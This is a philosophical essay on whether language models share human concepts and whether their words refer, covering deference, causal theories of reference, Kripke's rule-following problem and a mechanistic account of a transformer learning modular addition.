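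Butlin's example is a chatbot that has the information that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin. A user asks about a rash that seems to come from a marker pen, and the chatbot calls the pen mark a tattoo. The user corrects it, and from then on it uses the word properly. Butlin says its deference to human users would then give us reason to credit it with the concept of a tattoo. The "expert" it defers to is just an ordinary speaker who knows what tattoos are.

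Butlin requires a change in how the system represents things, not only in what it says, so his account rules out Block's machine, which has no representation of arthritis to revise. It also rules out the pliable reciter, however readily the reciter accepts correction, if its memorised fragments don't let it use what it knows about the number 7 in one sum to help with another. Butlin therefore relies on both criteria, using internal representation to establish that a system has concepts and deference to determine which public concepts they are.

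He expected chatbots to pass his test, because a chatbot that resisted normal usage would be bad at its job. He thought a chatbot might have a carefully maintained store of knowledge about technical medical terms and count as an expert itself. These predictions are reasonable for a well-designed machine, but they aren't evidence that any existing model is disposed in this way.

### Sharing concepts without accepting correction

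Butlin describes two other ways in which language might spread concepts, and thinks that both would work for chatbots too.

Schroeter and Schroeter observe that someone who thinks about Hesperus twice in a row takes it for granted that both thoughts are about the same thing, whereas she might have to find out that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus. They suggest that we also take it for granted that our concepts are about the same things as other people's words. A word and many people's concepts then form a single tradition with a shared content. For example, when Butlin learned that there was an architectural genre called "prairie style", he acquired a concept that took its content directly from the phrase. A chatbot could likewise assume that its users mean the same thing by "shingles" as it does, unless something suggests that a particular user means something else.

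Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan hold that a concept's content depends on what the thinker uses it to track. We track many things through what other people tell us. Someone who knows there are curlews nearby only because a friend mentioned hearing them is still tracking curlews. Fodor compares relying on experts to using a scientific instrument. A chatbot that has never had a headache could track its users' headaches through their reports.

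Neither account requires the thinker to be disposed to accept correction. A model that never let anyone change how it used "headache" could still keep track of headaches through its users' reports. One can therefore accept Burge's conclusion about the patient and still deny that a model must be disposed to defer.

### From GPT-3 to assistants and agents

Butlin thought that chatbots could have our concepts but that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could not. GPT-3's function was to continue a text in a likely way. He argued that to do this, it needed to represent only words and the patterns they form, not the things the words refer to.

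GPT-3 got 64.3 per cent of the questions right on one trivia test without being given any helpful context. Butlin considered two explanations for such answers. A model could answer that Richard I was king before John because it represented the succession, or because it represented that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He preferred the second explanation, partly because one would expect GPT-3 to repeat popular misconceptions as well.

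Butlin distinguishes an artefact's proper function from uses that people find for it later without changing it, such as the diagnosis of illness, for which GPT-3 could be used. The proper function is the intended performance that guided how people made or modified the artefact. In his view, only proper functions determine what a system represents.

Butlin treated chatbots and language models as two kinds of system, which was natural at the time. Today's chatbots are language models that have been through posttraining. By his definition, posttraining makes a difference because developers use it to make the answers more helpful and accurate. When developers train a model as an agent, for example to repair software, they change its weights according to whether the repairs worked. Answering helpfully and repairing software are intended performances that guide how people modify the model, and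 many such performances concern more than text. Butlin's distinction now separates a base model from the assistant that developers make out of it.

One doubt is that most of a model's representations probably come from pretraining, and later training may only change which of them it uses. Another is that raters may prefer answers that merely sound right. The second doubt is weaker for agents, since a repaired program either runs or fails, however convincing the explanation that came with it.

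Butlin may also have been too strict about GPT-3. He asks what information a system needs for its task, and he admits that his inferences about this are uncertain. Predicting text may require more than information about words. Othello-GPT was trained only to continue lists of moves, yet it represented the board and used that representation to choose moves. The example doesn't settle the matter, because text about skin leaves out much about skin, unlike a list of Othello moves, which completely determines the board.

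*Distinctively Human*, a commentary on Shea's work, criticizes recent models much as Butlin criticized GPT-3. It argues that they produce strings of words that happen to express facts, rather than recalling the facts. It adds that they fail a "plug-and-play" test for having genuine concepts. Shea replied that having concepts needn't require passing this test, so models could still meet Butlin's weaker demand for representations they can recombine.

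### Greenberg's objection

Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, argues that deference explains much less than most philosophers suppose. They seldom say what deference is. It could be just belonging to a community and not stubbornly insisting on a deviant usage. It could be intending to mean whatever the experts mean. Or it could be tending to revise one's usage on noticing that it differs from the experts'.

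Butlin acknowledges that the notion of deference is underspecified, and answers this complaint by choosing a version close to the tendency to revise. Of Greenberg's three versions, that tendency is the most demanding and the easiest to test.

Greenberg's deeper objection applies even to that version. On many theories, having the concept of jazz means being disposed to get jazz right, for instance by applying the concept to jazz and not to other music. Suppose a listener who can't recognise jazz defers to a friend who can. The friend may be out of the room when the music starts, may not bother to speak, or may be tired and make a mistake. At best, deference disposes the listener to follow his friend's corrections, so it doesn't give him the disposition to get jazz right that these theories identify with having the concept.

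Greenberg uses the same reasoning against Fodor's comparison of experts with instruments. The listener doesn't consult his friend every time he uses the word, but usually decides for himself and is only sometimes corrected. The comparison better fits a chatbot that knows about its users' headaches only from their reports, because it relies on those reports every time.

A theorist could reply that deference is a second way of having a concept, alongside mastering it. Peacocke treats it this way, and Butlin's test fits the same pattern. But Greenberg asks what the two ways have in common that makes them both ways of having the same concept. Without an answer, the second way looks like an exception philosophers have added to save their theory, and they would have no good reason to stop at one.

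He thinks there are many other cases. Judges seem to have reasoned about opportunity costs before most of them had encountered any economics, and they may not have known there was anyone to defer to. Newton had thoughts about mathematical limits before anyone fully understood the concept. A child who keeps misusing a word despite correction may sometimes still be misusing the adults' concept rather than using one of her own.

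*Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism* suggests an answer for cases where people do defer. Speakers implicitly understand their language as a shared practice that extends over time and that they can be mistaken about. The patient already took "arthritis" to be a word he might get wrong, so holding him to the doctors' usage respects his own beliefs. This answer works for a model only if the model has a similar understanding of language. Accepting corrections is some evidence that it does, but a model could accept them without that understanding.

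Greenberg proposes that having a concept consists, at least partly, in being responsible to its standards, whether or not one is disposed to meet them. People can become responsible to a standard through deference, but also by making a promise, joining in an activity or belonging to a community. He grants that some disposition to meet the standards may be necessary. Someone who cheats at chess is still subject to the rules, but someone who moves the pieces at random may not be playing chess.

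Under Greenberg's proposal, the stubborn adder might have the concept of addition. A person who gives the public answers to arithmetic questions is responsible to the standards of arithmetic even if he never listens to complaints, and a model that does the same work might be too. A sceptic will say that the responsibility belongs to the company that runs the model. Greenberg was writing about people, and his proposal doesn't settle whether the model or the company is responsible.

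### Who corrects the experts?

Some people must have the concept of arthritis without deferring to others, because if everyone's concept took its content from someone else's, nobody's would have any content. In the traditional picture, as Butlin describes it, experts' concepts get their content from their own detailed and accurate conceptions, and other people's concepts get theirs from the experts'. Experts therefore don't have their concepts by deferring, so deference can't be necessary for everyone.

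According to Sawyer, Burge thought in a later paper that the most competent speakers settle what a word means by considering typical examples and gradually agreeing on a description. For "sofa", the description might be "upholstered furniture for two or more people to sit on". Even when they agree on the meaning, they can all be wrong about what sofas are, because they are trying to describe real objects.

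Burge imagines a man who knows all this and recognises sofas reliably, but comes to suspect that they are works of art or religious objects, and suggests sensible ways to find out. The man is mistaken, but he isn't confused about the word, and he has the concept of a sofa, since his theory is about sofas. Burge then imagines a community in which the man's double is right. The objects that look like sofas there are works of art or religious objects, and would typically collapse if anyone sat on them. The double has thoughts about those objects and none about sofas. Sawyer concludes that social externalism doesn't depend on incomplete understanding.

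The sofa sceptic rejects what the experts say about sofas, so a test that counted every refusal of correction as a failure would wrongly imply that he lacks the concept. Butlin's wording may avoid this result, because it concerns which things fall under a concept, and the sceptic and the experts call the same objects sofas.

Similarly, a model might have more accurate information about arthritis than a doctor and reject her correction because it has better evidence. That wouldn't show that the model lacks the concept. But the case for attributing the concept to it would then have to rest on its own detailed and accurate conception of the disease, which is inside the model and is what a defender of the internal-computation criterion would look for anyway.

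### How little understanding is enough

At the other extreme, a thinker may understand so little that deference can't help. Putnam imagines a man who points at a snowball and asks, "Is that a tiger?" He thinks the man's word still refers to tigers, but that the man hasn't really acquired it and there isn't much point in discussing tigers with him. How much a speaker must know depends on the culture and the topic. English speakers have to know roughly what tigers look like but needn't be able to tell elms from beeches, though another community might require its speakers to tell the trees apart.

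Peacocke, whom Greenberg quotes, sets a very low minimum: people can have thoughts about red if they are willing to make sincere statements with the word "red", know that it is a colour word and defer to other speakers. Butlin notes that Jessica Brown and Sanford Goldberg are stricter, and hold that people can fail to share a concept if one of them understands too little or has a radically different conception.

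The way we talk about people's beliefs may not settle who is right. Andrés Balsera argues that we can sometimes use a word to report what someone thinks even though she lacks the concept it expresses. If so, it may sound natural to say that the old judges thought about opportunity costs even if they lacked the concept. Greenberg's examples rely heavily on what sounds natural, and he admits that a critic could reinterpret them, but he argues that there is no good theoretical reason to do so.

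Language models seldom have trouble meeting Putnam's minimum, since any of them can say that tigers have stripes, but they lack experience. A chatbot may know more about the causes and treatments of headaches than most people who get them, yet have no idea what a headache feels like. Butlin points out that the reverse is usually true of people, who know what a headache feels like but not what causes it or how to treat it.

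Some philosophers think that having certain concepts, such as those of pain and red, requires having had the corresponding experience. Derek Ball denies this on social externalist grounds, using Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who knows all about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary can read and write about red, so she can acquire the concept from the word, as anyone else can. If she had a different concept, she and a person outside the room would express different thoughts when they both said that seeing red is an experience.

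Butlin's case doesn't depend on Ball being right. Even if some special concept of red is available only to people who have seen red, Mary has another that is enough to understand the sentence "rashes are typically red". Butlin also cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy but learned to read and write, took a degree and became an author. Nobody doubts that she understood English, and it is far from clear that she didn't understand the word "red".

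## The view that a model must also intend to follow others' usage

Butlin's test checks whether a system would change its use of a word to match the experts', but not whether it intends to follow them. Some philosophers think that taking over a word's meaning from other people requires intending to use the word as they do. If they are right, a model without intentions would mean nothing by "arthritis", even if it represented the disease well internally and readily accepted correction. Their arguments are mostly about what a model's words mean, and only some also apply to its concepts.

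### Luke and Peano

The opposing view is that a word's history may be enough for it to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine that Luke first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article, which wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano. So his word "Peano" refers to Peano, although his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel.

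Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by the chain of speakers and writers that connects Luke's use of the name to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the pattern would not refer to anyone, because no such chain would connect it to Peano.

Suppose a language model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. The model has received only strings of symbols, but people used those strings to talk about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think this may be enough for the model's word to refer to him. They don't claim to have proved this, because it depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community in the right way. They also leave aside whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers to anyone.

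They compare the model with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. If he learned to write sensible messages, most people would accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano. The example makes it hard to argue that isolation from the world is what stops a model's words from referring. But Izzy is a person who presumably means something by his messages, and critics deny that models mean anything by theirs.

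### Napoleon the aardvark

The idea that names pass from speaker to speaker comes largely from Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Kripke added that whoever takes over a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, her "Napoleon" doesn't refer to the emperor, although she learned the name from people who were talking about him. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out, Putnam similarly thinks that a speaker who uses a word such as "water" must intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as other speakers do.

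This intention is different from a readiness to accept correction. A man may insist to every biologist that spiders are insects, yet still intend "insect" to mean what they mean by it, because he thinks they are wrong about spiders. An actor reciting lines in a language he doesn't know may change a word whenever his coach objects, but only to please the coach.

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some version of Kripke's condition is plausible. It can't require Luke to intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, because the person who fits them is Gödel. Nor can it require explicit thoughts about reference and speech communities, because small children use names successfully without such thoughts. That leaves an implicit intention to use a word as one's community does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have this intention, since one might hold that intending anything requires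 consciousness or goals of one's own.

### Why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen

Ostertag (2025) argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history can't determine its reference by itself. The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, because people here have never come across XYZ. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Wherever people have used the word for H₂O, oxygen was present too, since H₂O contains it. To explain why one thing is the case and not another, we have to cite a difference between them, and the word's history doesn't provide one here.

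Ostertag looks for the difference in our deference to chemists. Chemists use "water" in the presence of H₂O, but that doesn't explain the difference, because oxygen is present too. Nor can we say that they use the word only for pure samples of H₂O and never for pure oxygen, because they also ask for a glass of drinking water, which isn't pure.

If we defer only to what chemists say in their scientific work, ordinary speakers would have to defer to some of the chemists' uses of "water" and not to others, and a theory that mentions only the word's history can't explain how they do it. The standard varies even in the laboratory. A chemist will accept ordinary water for a warm bath to heat a reaction, but she means something stricter by "water" in a study that is sensitive to isotopes.

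This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that history alone gave "water" its reference in English. It is less clearly a problem for the claim about models, because the English word does refer to H₂O, and a model might inherit that reference however the word acquired it. But the aardvark example shows that someone can pick up a word without inheriting its reference, so defenders of the claim still have to explain what makes a model's use a continuation of ours. Ostertag accepts that there would be no barrier in principle if models could intend to follow others' usage, or if reference didn't require deference, but he doubts that either is true.

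### Sita and the bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further and conclude that everything a language model writes is meaningless. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if their producer has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat, so her listeners think she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though the situation and her audience both favoured the other meaning.

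In a variation, Sita overhears the sentence and later reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. She doesn't know which kind of bat it was, and her word "bat" means whatever the first speaker intended. So deference can replace Sita's own intention about which kind of bat she means, but only if someone else had such an intention.

They then extend the argument to all words. A string of letters means nothing in itself, and infinitely many possible languages could give it a meaning. "There is something in the boot" might be about a car in British English, but is about footwear in Canadian English. A speaker therefore has to connect her words with one set of conventions, which requires some beliefs about what the words mean and an intention to express something with them.

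These beliefs and intentions can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat", that is her implicit intention to talk about the animal.

This is also their answer to weak deference, which depends only on a word's history. In their version of the Peano case, a reader forms a new concept when she reads the name on a web page. She can combine this concept with her others and is disposed to express it by saying "Peano". Her deference consists in these facts. If she later gave the name to an aardvark, she would need a second concept, which would explain her new use of the name. They argue that a model has the word's history but no concept of this kind.

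Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider conceptual-role theories, which are most plausible for words like "and". They reply that an electronic circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on can follow the same pattern as our inferences with "and". The circuit might be controlling a light, and nothing in it need stand for a claim that could be true or false. A model's "and" would express conjunction only if the strings on either side of it expressed claims. This counts against the view that the pattern is enough by itself, but it doesn't independently show that a model's "and" is meaningless, because it relies on their earlier conclusion that the rest of the model's sentences express nothing.

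### Does "bat" get only one vector?

The second premise depends on how models process text, which we can check. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word stands for the animal or the equipment, and that therefore no internal state of the model could determine which meaning the word has.

That is true only of the first step. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that older systems such as Word2vec gave each word a single fixed vector, so that "bank" had the same one in texts about rivers and texts about money. A transformer also starts from fixed vectors, but its attention heads then take the surrounding words into account. In simplified form, a head computes for the word at position *i*

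new vectorᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ,

where the *xⱼ* are the vectors of the words in the context and *V* is a matrix set in training. The weights *aᵢⱼ* add up to 1 and are larger for words that matter more to word *i*. If "cricket" comes earlier in the text, it contributes to the new vector for "bat", and "cave" would contribute something else. This happens again at every layer.

The resulting vectors do separate the meanings of ambiguous words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite 2019 work by Coenen and colleagues on BERT, an early transformer, in which the vectors for different uses of an ambiguous word clustered by sense.

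BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, however, whereas a chatbot writes from left to right. The relevant state is the one that led it to choose "bat", and that state can depend only on the text so far. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest a test for such cases. If a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi" and "kiwi" means the bird, the names of other birds should also have been likely at that point. A model that might have written "squirrel" instead of "bat" was in a different state from one that might have written "racket". If the sentence is the first thing the model writes and nothing before it suggests a topic, there may be no answer as to which meaning "bat" has, whereas there would still be an answer for Sita because she saw something in the window.

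Other claims about processing have similar problems. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that tokens are often fragments of words, and that when a model is asked the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, it has stored only which fragments tend to occur together. But later layers combine fragments, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to Greek text and to photographs, so it can't be just a record of English fragments that occur together.

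They also claim that encoding text as tokens destroys the information about its communicative function. But Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, trained probes to tell from a model's internal states whether a user who shared something wanted recognition or an evaluation. The probes worked in six models from four families, including three that didn't act on the difference by default. This shows that models can represent a user's intention, but not that they have intentions of their own.

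*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* gives a different reason to doubt that language models have intentions. People's communicative intentions are fairly stable and fit with their other intentions and beliefs, while a model's might do so only within a single session. This judgement was about the models of early 2024, and it concerns intentions to persuade or inform someone, which require much more than an intention to use "Peano" as other people do.

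None of these findings refutes Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point that a vector or a cluster of vectors, like a string of letters, could have infinitely many interpretations. But the same is true of the states of Sita's brain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that her implicit beliefs consist of internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with the properties of those things. If such units are enough for Sita, researchers can look for them in a model. If she needs something more, they should say what it is. One candidate is Coelho Mollo and Millière's proposal that training gives internal states the function of carrying information about the world.

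### Can training take the place of an intention?

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they produce still refer. People mostly use familiar names automatically, without intending anything about how others use them. Koch concludes that a speaker needs Kripke's intention only when she first picks up a name. After that, it is enough that she doesn't decide to use it differently.

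In his view, the intention matters because it keeps new uses of a name continuous with earlier ones. People need the intention because they are free to use a name differently, as the aardvark's owner did. A model doesn't need it, because developers build the model to use words as they are used in its training text, and this design keeps its uses continuous with earlier ones.

But models do take up new uses of old names. If a user explains that her aardvark's name is Napoleon and asks for a story about his breakfast, a chatbot will write about the aardvark. Koch allows that a chatbot can borrow a name from a user for one conversation. The model then has two uses of "Napoleon" it could be continuing, and its developers' design, which is for it to imitate human usage, doesn't determine which. Either its internal state or the conversation must determine that, as with "bat".

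Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that models don't use words exactly as people do, because they learn from statistics about where words occur and can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that he meant only that developers design models to match human usage, whatever the mechanism. He adds that speakers can use a name to refer to something without being able to recognise it. Koch's reply seems right, and the beach ball is a weaker example now that many chatbots accept pictures.

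Green thinks there is an easier way to show that a model's words have meaning. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term *phatic act* for uttering words as words of a particular language, in accordance with its grammar. Green can perform one by saying "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means, so long as he is sensitive to which word is the noun and which is the verb. The words still have their Swahili meaning. Dust that settled in the shape of the written sentence would contain no words, because grammar played no part in forming the pattern. Since models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings.

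Koch answers that phatic acts require intentions too. Someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't used the English word, however good her grammar is. But on his own account, a model's design can replace the intention to preserve a name's reference, and it is hard to see why it couldn't also replace the intention to speak English.

His other objection is better. Suppose he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka", and someone he has never heard of happens to have it. His use of the name doesn't refer to that person, even though his grammar is correct. Sensitivity to grammar doesn't connect a name to a particular person, so an account of reference also needs something like the name's history.

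### Meaning without mental states

Grindrod suggests that both sides rely too much on theories of the mind. What gives a sentence its meaning is a separate question from what gives a thought its content. Sentences belong to a language that already exists, so a speaker can rely on meanings that other people have established. Intentions may have been necessary to set up the conventions of English, but it doesn't follow that everyone who uses those conventions needs the same intentions.

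Gareth Evans thought that a community associates a body of information with each name. *Producers* deal with the named thing directly and can add to the information, while *consumers* only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod proposes that language models are consumers of every name they use. Evans still required speakers to intend to take part in a practice of using a name, mainly to settle which of several practices they were following. Grindrod suggests that the surrounding text could often settle this instead.

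On Ruth Millikan's theory, people keep using a word because doing so benefits both speakers and hearers, and this history gives the word its function. A particular use has meaning if that function helps explain why it occurred, whatever was in the speaker's mind. The function of "bat" helps explain a model's output, because training has made the model sensitive to the patterns that result from people's reasons for using the word, but it doesn't help explain an ant's track.

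Grindrod doesn't conclude that models have meaningful internal states, since a model trained on an invented language whose words referred to nothing would presumably predict its text just as well. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar case against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who compare a model's output to a photocopy that keeps the meaning of the original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the model isn't sensitive to meaning, because training would produce the same model if people wrote the same texts but meant very different things by them.

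That is true, but it will hardly surprise a social externalist, because Burge's patient is also exactly the same in two communities that mean different things by "arthritis". A person who grew up among speakers of the other language would notice many of the differences, because she could see what people were talking about. For words she had learned only from books, she would be no better able to notice them than the model.

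Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that meaning is "a low bar" and doesn't require a mind. They point out that we rely on meaning even when we criticise chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays, and it attributed lines to them that she hadn't written. Anyone who calls those quotations false is taking ChatGPT's words in their ordinary sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that we treat a model's output as if a competent speaker had produced it, and they call the meaning we then find in it *ersatz*. This can also explain how Guinzburg could call the quotations false, so the example doesn't decide between the two views.

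### From words to concepts

The bat examples are about how Sita puts a thought into words. The English word "bat" is ambiguous, but her thought already contains only one of the two concepts, and her intention determines which one the word expresses. That intention can't also give her the concept, because nobody can intend to talk about the animal without already having a concept of it. The examples therefore don't show what having a concept requires.

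Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for denying that models have the relevant intentions also can't support an argument that models lack concepts because they lack intentions. One of those reasons is that models can't acquire concepts from their training data, so the argument would be circular.

Meaningful words and concepts can each occur without the other. Green's Swahili sentence is about a dog even if the person who recites it has no idea what dogs are. Someone who mumbles "bat" in her sleep has the concept, but perhaps says nothing about bats. So a model might have no concepts even if Grindrod and Koch are right about its words, and it might have concepts even if everything it wrote were meaningless.

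The case for intentions does apply to lexical concepts that a thinker can get only through a word. Luke had no concept of Peano before he read the article, and only the name connects him with Peano. Something has to make his new concept a concept of Peano and not of Gödel, so Kripke's question about the name also arises for the concept. If an intention supplies the connection, it has to be an intention to use the word as the article did, since Luke can't yet have intentions about Peano.

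How much this requirement adds to the other two criteria depends on what the intention involves. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, the reader only needs to have formed the concept from the text, be able to combine it with other concepts, and tend to express it with the name. A model would meet this standard if training on text about Peano had produced an internal state that combined with others and led the model to write "Peano". The standard would then add to the internal-computation criterion only a fact about where the state came from. A stricter view might require the model to understand that "Peano" is a word it shares with other people and could be using wrongly. Accepting corrections would be some evidence of this understanding, but the actor also accepts corrections and may not care what his lines mean.

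The electronic circuit example applies to concepts more directly and doesn't depend on intentions. If the same pattern of activity can carry out a logical operation or control a light, then a complete description of a model's internal workings might still not determine what its states represent.

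## Can a model's internal workings show which rule it follows?

An electronic circuit can follow the pattern of "and" while only controlling a light. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke described a similar gap between pattern and meaning in people's use of "plus". Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about rules, he asked what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus", and not another operation that has given the same answers so far. Kripke was writing about people, but his question also raises a problem for the internal-computation criterion, which credits a model with the concept of addition if it contains the right procedure. If nothing about a person determines which operation she means, researchers may not find anything in a network that does so either.

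### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Everyone has some such limit, and 57 keeps the example small. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He knows that 68 and 57 make 125. His claim is that she has always used "plus" for a different operation, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

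All the sums she has done fit quus as well as they fit addition. If she meant quus, 125 is the wrong answer to the question as she has always understood it.

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic lets her remember her past perfectly and asks which fact about it made "plus" mean addition. She might say that she learned to add by counting, so to add 68 and 57 she puts 68 marbles in a heap with 57 others and counts them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which matches counting only for small heaps. If she explains "count" by a further rule, he can reinterpret that rule too. Kripke considers about ten candidates, including mental images, the greater simplicity of addition and the workings of a calculator, and rejects them all.

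### Can dispositions answer the sceptic?

A disposition is the candidate closest to what researchers test in a model. Before anyone asked her about 68 and 57, the woman was already disposed to answer 125, which seems to rule out quus.

Kripke's first objection is that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and she has no disposition to add those. So her dispositions also fit "skaddition", which gives the sum if she could add the numbers within her lifetime and gives 5 otherwise.

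One reply is that she would give the right sum if she had a large enough brain and a long enough life. Kripke answers that nobody knows what a person would do if her brain were stuffed with extra matter. She might go mad, or start answering 5. We could stipulate that she would carry out her intention to add, but then we assume what we had to explain.

A defender of dispositions can avoid the giant brain by appealing to smaller dispositions. The woman can add two digits, write down the last digit of the result, carry the 1 if there is one and move a column to the left. These steps, repeated often enough, give the sum of numbers of any length. The sceptic may suggest that she would do something different at the millionth column. But we can study how her process works to see whether it depends on the number of columns already added, without waiting for the millionth. This seems a good answer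 to the objection about finiteness, and a circuit might show the same kind of fact about a model.

Examining a model's internal workings does less to answer Kripke's other objections. One is about mistakes. Someone might always answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. If she means whatever operation her answers follow, then she is doing some other operation correctly, and we can't say, as we would like to, that she is adding badly.

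The other problem is that a disposition only describes what she will say. If she means addition, then 125 is what she *ought* to say, even if she is tired and says 115. Kripke thinks almost all the problems with dispositions come down to this one.

Philosophers have tried to meet Kripke's challenge in different ways. Paul Horwich argues that plain facts can have consequences for what we ought to do. If people ought to believe what is true, and it is true that 68 + 57 = 125, then they ought to believe that. He bases meaning on the dispositions of a whole linguistic community, so an individual who departs from them can be wrong. Crispin Wright thinks we can accept what a person means as a basic fact that doesn't consist of simpler ones. Kripke found this mysterious, because a state of a finite mind would have to cover infinitely many cases. Wright replies that ordinary intentions do this. A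 landowner's intention to prosecute anyone who trespasses covers every possible trespasser, although he hasn't thought of each one.

### Kripke's community

Kripke agrees that people mean things by their words, and calls the opposite conclusion "insane and intolerable". In the solution he finds in Wittgenstein, we stop looking for a fact that makes it true that Jones means addition by "plus", and ask instead when we are entitled to say that he does. We are entitled to say so if his answers agree with ours in enough cases. If a customer asks for five red apples and the grocer counts out five, each can take it that the other means five by "five". If the grocer's answers became bizarre, the customer would no longer have a reason to say this.

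Someone who had lived alone on an island since birth would have nobody to check him. If he felt sure that a blue thing was "green", nothing would make him wrong, so Kripke concludes that it makes no sense to say he is following a rule.

Simon Blackburn objects that a community is no better off than the islander. The answers we are collectively disposed to give are also finite, so they fit a version of skaddition too, and whatever seems right to all of us will count as right. The islander could also check what he says today against what he said yesterday. Kripke could reply that he never offered the community's agreement as the missing fact. Even so, Blackburn's objection makes it hard to see why other people's agreement should matter so much more than the islander's agreement with himself. John McDowell rejects the sceptic's starting assumption that understanding a rule means interpreting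 it. He thinks people learn to add by being trained in a custom, and can then add without interpreting a rule.

Kripke's answer differs from the deference criterion. Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis because he is ready to accept correction, whereas Kripke's Jones has to agree with other people in enough cases to count as meaning addition. By Kripke's standard, the stubborn adder means addition by "+", but not by "sum", which it also applies to products. We would have less reason to say that the pliable reciter means addition, because it often gets new sums wrong, even though it accepts correction.

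Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, note that this is difficult to apply to models, because a speaker belongs to a community that keeps correcting her, while a model under test faces a fixed list of questions with the answers already decided. They add that even ongoing correction by a community settles only which answers are right, not what enables a speaker or a model to give them.

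### A network that adds on a dial

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes almost completely how a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 works. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give their sum, starting again from 0 when the total reaches 113. Because so much of the network is understood, we can use it to see how far a full description helps answer Kripke's question.

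A dial with 113 marks can do this. Turn the pointer by *a* marks and then by *b* marks, and it ends at the answer, however often it has gone past the top. The network does the same with angles. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of an angle,

a → cos(wa), sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113,

and the whole number *k* determines how far round the dial each step of 1 goes. Next, it combines the two angles. Its attention and multilayer perceptron layers carry out two identities from school trigonometry:

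cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, that happens here only if *c* is the right answer.

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. With *k* = 14, each step of 1 goes 14/113 of the way round. The number 50 goes round six times and stops at 22/113 of a turn, and 80 goes round nine times and stops at 103/113. These two fractions add up to 125/113, or one full turn plus 12/113. The number 17 goes round twice and also stops at 12/113. The angles match, so 17 scores 1.

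But 25 stops at 11/113, right next to 17, and scores 0.998. If the network used only this dial, a little noise could make it answer 25. The network therefore uses five dials, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. On the second dial, 17 and 25 are almost opposite each other, so 25 scores −0.99 there. If all five dials count equally, 17 totals 5 and 25 totals about 1.4.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes the network's method as representing numbers as rotations and composing them. Nobody programmed the network to do this. The researchers inferred the method from the trained network's weights and activations, then tested their inference by replacing or removing parts of the network.

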